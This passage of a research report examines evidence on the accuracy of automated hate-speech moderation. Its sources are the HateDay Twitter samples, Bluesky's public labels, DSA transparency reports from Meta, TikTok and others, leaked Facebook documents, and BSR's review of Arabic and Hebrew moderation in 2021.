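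It is hard to say which system was right because each sentence's label came from its template, and no annotator judged whether "All [slur] are great people" is friendly, ironic or insulting. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the LLMs no definition of hate speech. The models might have agreed more often if they had received a platform's written rule. The templates did not vary dialect, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested. The study is good evidence that suppliers' systems differed in what they classified as hate speech in early 2025, but it can't show how often a real user would notice the differences.

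### A random day on Twitter

Template sentences and benchmark datasets contain far more hate speech than an ordinary feed does. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled from nearly every public tweet posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million tweets. Another team had collected them roughly ten minutes after they appeared. Tonneau and colleagues excluded retweets and drew 20,000 tweets at random in each of eight languages, plus 20,000 from each of four countries where most tweets are in English.

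The team recruited 36 people who knew the language or country and trained them until they agreed well on practice posts. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided. All three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, but nearly all the tweets were plainly harmless, which made agreement easier. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful.

Twitter's own filter was not available, so the team tested Perspective, public classifiers and two small LLMs. They measured average precision, which is higher when a model ranks hateful posts above the rest. Precision at a given rank is the share of posts down to that rank that are hateful. If a sample contains three hateful posts and a model ranks them first, fourth and tenth, the precision at those ranks is 100%, 50% and 30%, so the average precision is 60%.

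Across models, languages and countries, average precision was 87% on HateCheck's constructed sentences, 40% on academic datasets and 9% on the random tweets. The next table gives the best model's results for each sample of random tweets. Perspective was the best model for every sample except those for German and Nigeria.

| Sample | Academic datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|
| English | 58.9% | 10.1% |
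| French | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| German | 64.3% | 19.3% |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| Portuguese | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Arabic | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| Indonesian | 65.5% | 11.1% |
| Turkish | 31.4% | 6.5% |
| United States | 58.9% | 12.3% |
| India | 61.9% | 42.9% |
| Nigeria | 65.7% | 30.9% |
| Kenya | 31.6% | 9.1% |

Much of the fall is due to the rarity of hate speech. A model that ranked posts at random would have an average precision about equal to the share of hateful posts, which is 0.7% among the random tweets but more than half on HateCheck. The models therefore did much better than chance on the random tweets. They were still not accurate enough to remove posts on their own, and a buyer could not have learned this from the benchmark scores.

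Many of the tweets that the models scored highest were offensive but not hateful, and some were neutral tweets that quoted hate speech, including a question about whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". The models were most likely to miss hatred based on politics or gender.

The measured share of hateful posts also depends heavily on how hate speech is defined. HateDay includes attacks on people for their politics, which made up as much as 66% of the hateful tweets in German. When Tonneau and colleagues later expanded the dataset to 540,000 tweets and labelled them by Twitter's own policy, the hateful share of German tweets fell from 1.0% to 0.25%. Excluding only the political attacks would have reduced it to about 0.34%. The later study also tested a stronger LLM, GPT-5.1, which caught much of the hate speech but wrongly flagged a great many other tweets.

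### Nigerian and Kenyan English

The country samples are the closest these studies come to measuring dialect. On Nigerian tweets, Perspective's average precision was 8.6%, while a public classifier trained for Nigeria reached 30.9%. Local training data evidently helped, but some of the advantage may have come from the labels, because the HateDay annotators used guidelines based partly on those used for the Nigerian classifier.

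Perspective did far better on Indian tweets (42.9%) than on American ones (12.3%), so distance from American English can't explain the whole pattern. Hate speech was also more common in the Indian sample, which makes a high score easier to get. Tonneau and colleagues found that models did best where academic datasets covered the same targets of hatred as real tweets, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 samples. Performance was not significantly related to the amount of training data. With so few samples, and only 31 hateful tweets in the Kenyan one, these comparisons are suggestive at best.

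None of the samples separates dialects within a country. The American tweets include AAE, but the annotators did not record which ones, so nobody can calculate a false positive rate for its speakers from the published labels. Researchers could add dialect labels, perhaps by using a dialect estimator and then having AAE speakers check the results. Few of the tweets would be hateful, but a false positive rate is calculated only from non-hateful tweets, which are plentiful in a random sample.

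### How much people would have to read

If models can't be trusted to remove posts alone, moderators have to read the posts they flag. In most of the HateDay samples, moderators would have to read at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hate speech. Ten percent is 19,300 tweets a day for Kenya and 5.1 million for English. If each tweet had one reader and each moderator read 100 tweets an hour, the English tweets would require about 6,400 moderators working eight-hour days. Reading only 1% of tweets would catch 20% to 40% of the hate speech in most samples.

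Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) reached a comparable figure for Nigeria in an earlier study, *NaijaHate*. They pretrained a model on Nigerian tweets and estimated that moderators would have to read about 10,000 flagged tweets a day to deal with 60% of the country's hate speech.

The burden looks lighter if the aim is to reduce how many people see hate speech. In a simulation, the later Twitter study ranked tweets by their hate score and the attention they received in their first ten minutes, and three moderators then read each one. Preventing 80% of users' engagement with hateful tweets in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, or roughly $66 million. With the staff Twitter reported in 2023, moderation would have prevented about a quarter of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. The cost estimate does not account for the harmless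 posts that tired or mistaken reviewers would remove.

### What Twitter left up

Because the 2022 collection preserved the text of each tweet, Tonneau and colleagues could check five months later which tweets were gone. This check is the closest thing to an outside test of a major platform's whole moderation system, including software, reviewers and user reports. Of 706 hateful tweets in the random language samples, 144 (20%) were no longer available. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind 8.6% of the hateful tweets. The other missing tweets had been deleted individually, and Twitter's data did not show whether by the company or the writer.

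Hateful tweets were 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than other tweets, but the margin of error includes zero. Twitter suspended 8.4% of the users who had posted hate speech in the sample and 8.2% of those who hadn't. With other factors held constant, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets. Tweets that called for violence against a group were no more likely to disappear than other hate speech, but the sample had only 60 of them.

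Elon Musk took over the company a month into the five-month period, so the results may reflect moderation under both the old and new management. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the results mostly to the old management, because its moderators had several weeks to act and left up even blatant calls for violence.

The study is therefore strong evidence of missed violations. It can't be used to estimate the rate of wrongful removal, because a harmless tweet may have disappeared for many reasons, including deletion by its writer. It would also miss anything that software blocked in the first ten minutes, when an automatic filter is most likely to act. The team searched the original collection for severe hate speech and found explicit examples, so Twitter was not blocking all of it immediately. But the study could still have missed a filter that wrongly blocked friendly uses of a slur.

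### Bluesky's public log

Bluesky's moderation labels are public, so researchers can study them without this kind of guesswork. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, analysed 10.6 million labels that the service attached to posts in 2025. Its label for hate speech is "intolerant", which by default puts a warning on the post and leaves it up.

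Human moderators apply the "intolerant" label, so the audit tests human moderation, and its results suggest that people also find hate speech hard to judge. The median delay in applying the label was 13 days, compared with 5.5 seconds for pornography, which software labels. Members of the research team judged 111 posts labeled "intolerant" and agreed that 74 of them (67%) were harmful in some way. For pornography, they agreed every time.

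The researchers saw each post alone, and four in five of the "intolerant" posts were replies. Bluesky's moderators may have had context from the conversation that the researchers lacked. However, agreement was no better for posts that began a conversation (14 of 23) than for replies (60 of 88), so missing context may not be the main reason for the disagreements.

In a separate random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers found 17 that warranted a label of the kind human moderators apply, such as "intolerant", "rude" or "threat". Bluesky had labelled none of them. Moderators mostly read posts that users report, and apparently nobody had reported these. As on Twitter, the audit found many more missed posts than wrongful decisions it could identify, and it did not measure dialect.

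Even an open log is incomplete, because it contains the address of each post but not the text. Singh and colleagues could retrieve only about two-thirds of the posts that Bluesky had labelled. Most of the rest had been deleted or were no longer accessible.

### Access to removed posts under European law

The larger platforms publish much less. They submit their statements of reasons under the DSA to a public database, but Singh and colleagues cite research showing that the entries contain little information about the content. Outsiders can therefore count the removals but can't judge whether any of them was correct.

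Article 40(12) of the DSA lets researchers request data that is already public on a platform. In its first year, applicants met inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor data, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*. Even when a request succeeds, the data is of little use for studying wrongful removals, because removed posts are no longer public.

Another part, Article 40(4), covers data that platforms hold privately, which could include removed posts and the scores that led to their removal. A national regulator must first vet the researchers. According to the European Commission (2025), the conditions include independence from commercial interests, disclosure of funding, secure handling of personal data and affiliation with a research institution. The request must also be proportionate and help to investigate what the law calls systemic risks.

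This route opened slowly. The European Commission (2025) adopted the detailed rules in July 2025, and the Belgian media regulator Medienrat (2025) announced that regulators began assessing the first applications on 29 October. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026 but none had yet obtained any data. A Commission official said the process was improving. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) describes a meeting with platforms the day before to help advance the first requests.

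The law may not help much with AAE. Researchers outside Europe can apply, but their research has to concern risks in the EU, so a study of how a filter treats Black Americans might not qualify. A study of Turkish speakers in Berlin or of Caribbean French in Paris would have a better chance. The obligation to share data also falls on the largest platforms, not on every company that supplies their tools. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Google must provide data as a very large platform, but its subsidiary Jigsaw doesn't have to for Perspective.

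## What the companies report about their own accuracy

Outside researchers can't see removed posts, so the platforms' own statistics are the most direct evidence of how often they make mistakes. Since late 2025, Meta has published the share of its removals that it considers correct, and EU law requires the largest platforms to report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated systems. These figures combine hate speech with spam, nudity and every other violation. Hate speech is a small part of the total, so hate-speech removals could be much less accurate than the rest without noticeably changing the published figures.

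### How Meta estimates precision

Meta estimates precision by relabelling a multilingual sample of the content it has acted on. It describes the result as a range with 95% confidence, meaning that if it repeated the exercise with 100 new samples, about 95 of the ranges should contain the true figure.

Meta's explanation includes an example in which a precision of 98% to 99% means that 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 items "were incorrectly identified as violating". Meta must mean "correctly", the word it uses for the same numbers further down the page.

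With a simple random sample, Meta would need about 2,300 items to get a range as narrow as the one in the example. The range accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes in the labels. Meta acknowledges that labellers make mistakes, but says that these typically don't affect the measurement. Even random mistakes can affect it. If true precision is 90% and labellers get 5% of violating items and 5% of non-violating items wrong, measured precision is 86% (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05). Measured precision can also be too high if labellers share the misunderstandings behind the original decisions. With the same true precision, it is 95% if labellers repeat half of the original mistakes and make no others.

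The measure covers "the majority" of Meta's enforcement actions on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta does not specify which ones it leaves out.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision, the share of removals that were correct, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta also reported fewer mistakes in the United States that year. By the end of the first half of 2026, according to Meta, average precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Instagram's share of wrongful removals had therefore fallen from as much as 13% to about 8%. The change on Facebook is too small to interpret without ranges, which Meta did not give for these figures.

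An average can also obscure a short-lived rise in errors. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta calls "a very brief period". The company did not say how many posts the bug affected or which rules were involved.

### How many posts that means

In *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, published on the conservative news site The Post Millennial, Nightingale attributes to Meta totals of more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Meta's own summary of the quarter gives percentages but not these counts, so the counts are second-hand.

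The mistake counts fit the precision percentages. If precision was exactly 90% on Facebook, 36.5 million mistakes would mean 365 million removals. If it was exactly 87% on Instagram, 16.2 million mistakes would mean about 125 million. The total would be roughly 490 million removals in three months, including 53 million mistakes, or more than 570,000 mistakes a day. These totals also fit Meta's statements that it removed less than 1% of the quarter's content overall and less than 0.1% by mistake. If the quarter's content came to 200 billion items, the shares would be about 0.25% and 0.03%.

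Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* reports that the company removed over 790 million items on Facebook in the first quarter of 2025, counting only those for which it could notify the user. The total implied by the precision measure is less than half of that. Meta was removing less by the autumn, which may explain some of the gap, but the measure may also leave out many removals. If so, the number of mistakes could be well above 53 million.

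### Overturn rates by language

Article 42 of the DSA requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report indicators of accuracy for each of the EU's 24 official languages. The law at first set no common format, so each company chose its own indicator.

Meta chose to measure accuracy by its "automation overturn rate", the share of automatically actioned content that it later restored. In the first half of 2025, the rate for Facebook posts ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese (Meta, *Transparency Report for Facebook*, 2025). Meta also published the rate for Instagram and the number of reviewers the two platforms shared for EU content in each language.

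| Language | Facebook | Instagram | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 16.2% | 22.1% | 23 |
| English | 10.7% | 6.7% | 310 |
| Estonian | 6.4% | 16.8% | 3 |
| German | 18.5% | 7.1% | 635 |
| Irish | 6.3% | 9.9% | 0 |
| Italian | 23.1% | 6.6% | 343 |
| Maltese | 24.7% | 9.1% | 1 |
| Spanish | 20.6% | 6.1% | 3,045 |

The rate for Italian was more than three times as high on Facebook as on Instagram, while the rate for Estonian was much higher on Instagram. The two columns should be similar if the rate mainly reflects how well Meta's software understands a language. The types of violation and users' readiness to complain probably account for much of the difference. A low rate may also mean that few people were in a position to notice a mistake. Irish had one of the lowest rates on Facebook, and Meta listed no reviewers for it.

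Meta calls the rate only an approximate indicator, since "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". It also published an overall rate of 4.1% for the two platforms. This is lower than the rate for any single language on either platform, probably because the overall rate includes accounts. Software closed about 105 million Facebook accounts in the EU in those six months and removed about 19 million posts.

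### The first reports in a common format

The common-format reports of February 2026 covered the second half of 2025 and used a new EU template. The template gives every company the same machine-readable format and content categories, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). It includes fields for the accuracy, precision and recall of automated systems, both overall and in each official language.

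*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compiles the overall figures from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. The last column in the table below was added for this report and uses the other three to calculate what share of the items in each company's test set must have broken a rule.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share breaking a rule |
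|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.0000 | 0.9600 | 0.5200 | under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.0000 | 0.9700 | 0.7300 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.9900 | 0.9800 | 0.8700 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.9200 | 0.9600 | 0.9300 | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.8400 | 0.9400 | 0.9500 | impossible |
| TikTok | 0.9180 | 0.9760 | 0.9380 | about 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | about 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
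| YouTube, ads | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | about 59% |

The calculation works as follows. For every item that breaks a rule, a system with recall r misses 1 − r items and wrongly removes r × (1 − precision)/precision harmless ones. If a share p of all the items break a rule, the share of wrong decisions is p times the sum of those two amounts. Accuracy is 1 minus the share of wrong decisions, so:

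p = (1 − accuracy) / ((1 − r) + r × (1 − precision)/precision)

For TikTok this gives 0.082/0.085, or about 96%. Far less than 96% of TikTok posts break the company's rules, so it must have tested its system on something other than ordinary posts, perhaps on videos that software had already flagged. A system that removed everything in such a set would have a precision of 96%, nearly as high as the 97.6% TikTok reported. The reported figure therefore gives little idea of how well the software separates harmful posts from harmless ones.

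Snapchat's reported recall (95%), precision (94%) and accuracy (84%) can't all describe the same set of items. A system with that recall and precision would catch 95 of every 100 rule-breaking items, miss 5 and wrongly remove about 6 harmless ones. Its accuracy would be at least 95/106, or about 90%, because any harmless items it correctly left up would raise the figure. The company may have averaged the results of different systems or countries.

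Facebook's figures are consistent with a test on ordinary content, where violations are so rare that accuracy stays near 100% even if the system misses many of them. For every 100 rule-breaking items, the system missed 48 and wrongly removed about 2 harmless items. Missed violations outnumbered wrongful removals by about 22 to 1 on Facebook and about 12 to 1 on Instagram. User reports and human reviewers presumably caught some of what the software missed. The ratio for hate speech alone could be very different.

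The strangest figure in the table is YouTube's recall for user content, which, taken literally, means that its software found only 15 of every 10,000 items that broke a rule. YouTube also reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative. If a system with that recall and precision had been responsible for all of them, there would have been about 17 billion rule-breaking items in six months, or 36 for each of YouTube's monthly users in the EU. YouTube probably measured something else. Trujillo and colleagues note that the company gave ranges where the template asked for single values, but they don't explain the near-zero figure.

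Earlier figures can't safely be compared with the new ones either. TikTok (2025) reported moderation accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. Six months later, under the new template, the figure was 91.8%. A change in the definition is a much simpler explanation than worse moderation, though both are possible. TikTok's count of EU removals also rose from 27.8 million to 112 million between the two periods, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. That rise also suggests a change in what the company counts.

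TikTok published its next report in August 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok continues to add users in EU*, notes that the company's moderation staff had shrunk considerably since 2024. Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, writes that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. If TikTok's earlier precision of 97.6% still held, about 2.3 million of those automatic removals were mistakes.

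### Missing languages and conflicting counts

Only four of the eight platforms gave accuracy figures by language, which the template requires. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, LinkedIn 22 and X only 7. (Trujillo and colleagues contradict themselves on LinkedIn, which they elsewhere describe as reporting by country.) Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of its content.

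Accuracy figures by country are a poor substitute for figures by language. Belgium's figure would combine Dutch, French and German, so a system could do badly in one of them and still do well on average. Even figures for every language would not reveal dialect bias, because the English figure would combine every variety of English used in the EU.

The totals in the companies' reports should match those in the DSA's public database of statements of reasons. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two for actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms of service.

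| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |
| YouTube, user content | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |

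Precision is of limited use without the number of removals it applies to. YouTube reports precision of about 86%, which would mean around 4 million mistakes if applied to the company's own removal total, but only about 23,000 if applied to the total in the database.

The two sources also disagree about whether decisions were automated. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automatic moderation but marked no statements in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, although it had supposedly acted on almost all of the content the day users posted it, which Trujillo and colleagues find implausible. They suspect that separate teams prepare the two sets of data, especially at X, whose report was among the best of the eight but whose database entries were the worst.

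### Why Meta's two precision figures differ

Meta's EU figures for the second half of 2025 are better than its worldwide ones. On Facebook, precision was 96% in the EU and somewhat above 90% worldwide. On Instagram, it was 97% in the EU and somewhat above 87% worldwide. The share of removals that were wrong was therefore up to two and a half times as high worldwide as in the EU on Facebook, and up to four times as high on Instagram.

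One difference is that the EU template covers automated systems, while the worldwide measure also includes reviewers' decisions. Software handles most of the easy cases, such as spam, and reviewers get the doubtful ones, so the software's decisions may well be more accurate. But this can't explain the whole gap. Software made about 81% of Facebook's removals of ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025, and 86% of Instagram's. If those shares applied worldwide and the software was as precise everywhere as in the EU, an overall precision of 90% on Facebook would mean that only about 64% of reviewers' removals were correct. On Instagram, an overall precision of 87% would mean that only about 25% were. It is hard to believe that reviewers were wrong in three-quarters of their removals on Instagram.

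Meta's systems may perform worse outside Europe, where they handle many more languages and dialects. If so, that would be an important finding about bias. The two measures may also cover different kinds of content. Facebook has about 260 million monthly users in the EU, but its EU report lists only 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the first half of 2025, about 3% of the number Meta removed worldwide in the first quarter alone. The periods don't match exactly either, since the worldwide figures are for the third quarter. Meta could rule out some of these explanations by publishing its worldwide precision by language, with automatic and human decisions listed separately.

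### How much hate speech Meta removes

Facebook and Instagram removed 3.4 million pieces of hateful conduct worldwide in the first quarter of 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Meta was also finding less content before users reported it, so Rosen's 2021 figure of over 97% for the proactive rate on hate speech may be out of date. Prevalence has probably been steadier. In its report for the first half of 2026, Meta said prevalence had generally changed little and listed only nudity and graphic violence as exceptions.

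The EU reports for the first half of 2025 give more detail.

| Hateful conduct in the EU | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 923,388 | 1,443,511 |
| Removed by automated means | 453,083 (49%) | 1,282,382 (89%) |
| Share of all removals of ordinary posts | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| Posts demoted | 48,115 | 107,308 |

The share that software removed differs from the proactive rate because software can remove a post that a user reported, and a reviewer can remove one that software found. The table shows that the two platforms relied on automation to very different degrees, although they have the same owner and the same hate speech rules. A filter that misread a reclaimed slur could therefore do more damage on Instagram, where a reviewer was much less likely to make the decision. Demotions were rare by comparison, so Meta did not often choose this milder penalty for doubtful posts,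 at least in the EU.

TikTok and YouTube have comparable figures for all their rules together. According to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, about 0.5% of uploads, and found 99.1% of them before anyone reported them. It also reinstated 8.4 million videos. If those were all mistakes from the same quarter, worldwide precision was at most about 95%, below the 97.6% that TikTok reported for automated decisions in the EU. YouTube's nearest equivalent is the disputed total of 30 million actions against user content in the EU.

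### No separate figures for hate speech or dialect

Meta lists five measures for hateful conduct: prevalence, content actioned, proactive rate, appealed content and restored content. It does not list precision. The figures that Trujillo and colleagues compiled for the eight platforms don't separate hate speech from other violations. Maynard, who built a public dashboard from the DSA reports, says the template breaks down accuracy figures by service and language. It does not break them down by dialect or group of users.

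Hate speech removals are too small a share of all removals to estimate their precision from the overall figure. The 3.4 million pieces of hateful conduct that Meta removed in early 2025 were less than half a percent of the 790 million items it removed on Facebook alone. If all 3.4 million removals had been wrong, overall precision would have been less than half a percentage point lower than if all had been right. The share could be larger among the removals that the precision measure covers, but probably not large enough to make much difference.

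Uncertainty about accuracy makes it hard to estimate the number of wrongful removals. Facebook and Instagram together removed about 2.4 million pieces of hateful conduct in the EU in six months. If 90% of those removals were correct, about 240,000 were mistakes. If only 60% were correct, nearly 950,000 were mistakes.

A random sample of all Meta's removals would contain too little hateful conduct to measure the precision of removals in that category, since only about ten of every 2,300 items would be hateful conduct. Meta would have to sample those removals separately. About 860 posts would be enough to estimate a precision of around 90% to within two percentage points. At the rate Avadhanula and colleagues described, roughly 130 items per reviewer per day, labelling them would take one person about a week, or two weeks of work in total if a second person checked every label. An estimate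 for one dialect would need a similar number of posts in that dialect and labellers who speak it.

Meta's routine checks are unlikely to reveal a dialect gap by themselves. Before fully launching an automated tool, the company records what the tool would have done and has reviewers judge a selection of those decisions. After launch, it monitors how many actions the tool takes, how many users appeal and how many appeals succeed, and engineers may investigate abnormal numbers. These checks should catch a sudden failure, such as the bug of late 2025. But if a tool has misclassified posts in a dialect from the start, and the dialect's speakers appeal no more often than other users, the numbers will look normal.

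## Internal documents, commissioned reviews and Oversight Board cases

Some evidence about Meta's moderation goes beyond its public reports. Employees have leaked internal estimates, and Meta has let a consultancy and the Oversight Board examine some of its data and decisions. This evidence helps explain how mistakes happen, but much of it dates from 2019 to 2022, and little of it gives an error rate.

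### Facebook's estimates of what its software caught

In mid-2019 a senior engineer at Facebook estimated that the company's automated systems removed posts accounting for 2% of the views of hate speech on the platform. The engineer doubted that the share could rise above 10% to 20% in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy. In March 2021 another team put the share at 3% to 5%. The Wall Street Journal published both estimates in October 2021 after reviewing leaked documents, and its account also appears in Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*.

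Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech was above 97% at the time, and the two figures are compatible. Suppose 1,000 hateful posts get equal numbers of views. If software removes 40 of them and user reports lead to the removal of one more, the proactive rate is 98% (40 of 41), but the posts removed by software account for only 4% of the views.

The Journal also reported that in 2019 Facebook had cut the time reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. Such changes can raise the proactive rate even if the software catches no more than before. If software accounts for 40 removals and user reports lead to ten more, the proactive rate is 80% (40 of 50). If reports then lead to only one removal, the rate rises to 98% (40 of 41).

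Rosen replied for the company that prevalence was the better measure. Prevalence had fallen by almost half in three quarters, according to Fox Business' *Facebook says hate speech on platform has dropped nearly 50%*. It also reflects demotions and removals that follow user reports, so it shows users' exposure better than a count of automated removals does.

If the staff estimate was right, though, automated removal explains little of the fall. Without it, prevalence would have been about 5.3 views per 10,000 (5 divided by 0.95) instead of 5, still about half the 10 or 11 of a year earlier. This assumes that the estimate included the views that removed posts would otherwise have received. If staff counted only actual views, the estimate would leave out posts that software blocked on upload and so understate the software's effect.

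Both sides in this dispute were arguing about missed hate speech, and the leaked figure doesn't measure how many harmless posts Facebook took down. The figure is also more than five years old. The 52% recall Facebook reported in the EU for late 2025 covers all its rules together, so it doesn't show whether hate-speech detection has improved.

Other leaked documents suggest that averages hid large differences between countries. According to a 2021 slideshow quoted in New America's *Meta's Missteps*, most of the company's systems were much less effective outside the United States, partly because it lacked classifiers in languages other than English. In Afghanistan, Facebook had no list of local slurs and hate speech terms to build filters from, according to MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021). It also had not translated its hate speech pages into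 Dari or Pashto, so many users could not read the rules.

### Race-blind rules

Facebook's hate speech rules treated an insult to white people the same as one to Black people. *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*, a Washington Post article (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020), described internal documents indicating that the company had been more vigilant about slurs against white users while deleting innocuous posts by people of colour. Facebook was starting to re-engineer its software to concentrate on "the worst of the worst", which included slurs against Black people, Muslims, Jews, LGBTQ people and people of more than one race.

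According to an April 2020 document reported by the Post, statements of contempt, inferiority and disgust made up roughly 90% of the hate speech subject to removal. Several documents also showed that the software detected more comments denigrating white people than attacks on any other group. This may be partly because people tend to write "white people are disgusting" in plain words, while much racism is coded.

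Facebook's rules at the time banned such statements, so the 90% is not an error rate. The removals of innocuous posts by people of colour were wrongful, but the published accounts do not include a count of them.

A second Post article, published in November 2021 and republished by the Press Herald, reported that Facebook's researchers asked more than 10,000 users in 2019 to rate 75 examples of hate speech, including a racist post about four Democratic congresswomen. The researchers then proposed a fix for the software. According to the article, senior executives, including the policy chief Joel Kaplan, feared that the fix would protect some vulnerable groups over others, and a document prepared for Kaplan mentioned a possible backlash from "conservative partners". A copy of the article on MediaJustice's site cites the Post's sources as saying that Facebook settled for half-measures, which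 left minorities more likely to encounter racist language.

The documents are good evidence that Facebook knew its filter was better at finding some attacks than others. The evidence about the executives' motives is weaker because it comes partly from two anonymous sources. The survey measured which attacks people considered worst, which can help a company decide what to look for first, but it could not measure how often the filter wrongly flagged friendly posts by Black users.

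### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

The most detailed inside review covers Meta's moderation during the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, which broke out after protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem. Users complained that Facebook and Instagram were suppressing Palestinian posts, and the Oversight Board recommended an independent examination of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta commissioned one from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which published its findings in September 2022.

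BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by the conflict, read individual cases and analysed internal data. It found wrongful removals and missed violations in both Arabic and Hebrew. Wrongful removals were more common in Arabic, after adjusting for the number of speakers, and missed violations were more common in Hebrew. BSR found no sign that Meta had intended to favour either side, but concluded that the company's policies and practices had unintentionally affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently.

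Meta had a classifier for "hostile speech" in Arabic but none in Hebrew. This would have contributed to both findings, because no such software was removing Hebrew posts, whether hateful or harmless. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. When cases rose to as much as ten times the usual number on peak days, it had too few reviewers in either language.

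BSR also suspected a problem with dialects. Spoken Arabic varies widely between countries, and Meta may have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. Their mistakes would then have entered the training data, and the classifier would probably have repeated them. The Arabic classifiers were probably also trained on less Palestinian Arabic than other dialects. The laboratory studies found this mechanism for AAE, but BSR listed it among possible causes for Meta to investigate and did not publish a test of it. Hebrew reviewers were much less likely to misunderstand a post because of dialect, since Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel.

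The comparison per user is also weaker than a comparison of false positive rates. Suppose 1,000 Arabic speakers write 20,000 harmless posts during a crisis and 1,000 Hebrew speakers write 10,000. If the platform wrongly removes 0.1% of each group's posts, the Arabic speakers lose 20 and the Hebrew speakers lose 10. The rate per user is twice as high for Arabic speakers, although the false positive rate is the same. BSR cautioned that it had no data on how often posts in each language broke the rules. It considered Meta's figures too unreliable to publish in detail and said its work was not an audit.

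### Terrorism rules and hate speech rules

Many of the errors BSR found in Arabic had little to do with hate speech and arose especially under Meta's policies on dangerous organisations and on violence and incitement. The dangerous organisations policy banned praise of groups on Meta's list, which drew on American designations of terrorist organisations. Hamas was on the list and also governed Gaza, and Meta made no exception for praising it as a government. Palestinians were therefore more likely than Israelis to break the rule when they discussed politics.

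Removing such a post was an error only if the post did not praise the group, for example because it just reported the news. The penalties were harsher than those for hate speech, and they stayed on the accounts of people who did not appeal, even when the removal was a mistake.

The best-known error of the crisis came from a block list, not a classifier. A contractor's employee added the hashtag #AlAqsa to the list while copying terms from an updated US Treasury list, which included the Al Aqsa Brigade. Meta hid the hashtag from search results, although most people were using it to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

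BSR's clearest findings on hate speech were about missed violations. It found attacks on Palestinians, Arab Israelis, Jewish Israelis and Jewish communities abroad. Meta recorded the severity of each piece of hate speech but not its target, so it could not tell whether antisemitism had increased in May 2021. Groups that monitor antisemitism had collected posts that Meta failed to remove, but BSR could not verify their data. BSR gave no count of errors for each policy, so readers can't calculate from its review how often Meta wrongly removed Arabic posts as hate speech.

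### What Meta did next

Meta reported on its progress every year until December 2025. The table gives the recommendations most relevant to automated moderation.

| BSR's recommendation | Meta's reported response |
|---|---|
| Get a working Hebrew classifier | Launched one for hostile speech by September 2022 |
| Consider a classifier for particular Arabic dialects | Studied the idea, then decided to add software that identifies dialects |
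| Send Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect | Launched a system in November 2024 |
| Check the accuracy of terrorism-rule decisions in Arabic | Replied that it already did this |
| Track hate speech by the group it attacks | Dropped the project in 2025 |

Meta (2023) says it concluded from an internal assessment, which included two years of data, that matching posts to reviewers by dialect would make decisions on severe content more precise. The resulting system detects a post's dialect and prioritizes the moderators most likely to understand it. Meta (2025) expects fewer errors as a result but gives no error rate from before or after the change. The routing can help directly only when a person reviews the post, so it does not directly help with posts that software removes automatically unless the user appeals. Better human decisions may also eventually improve the training data.

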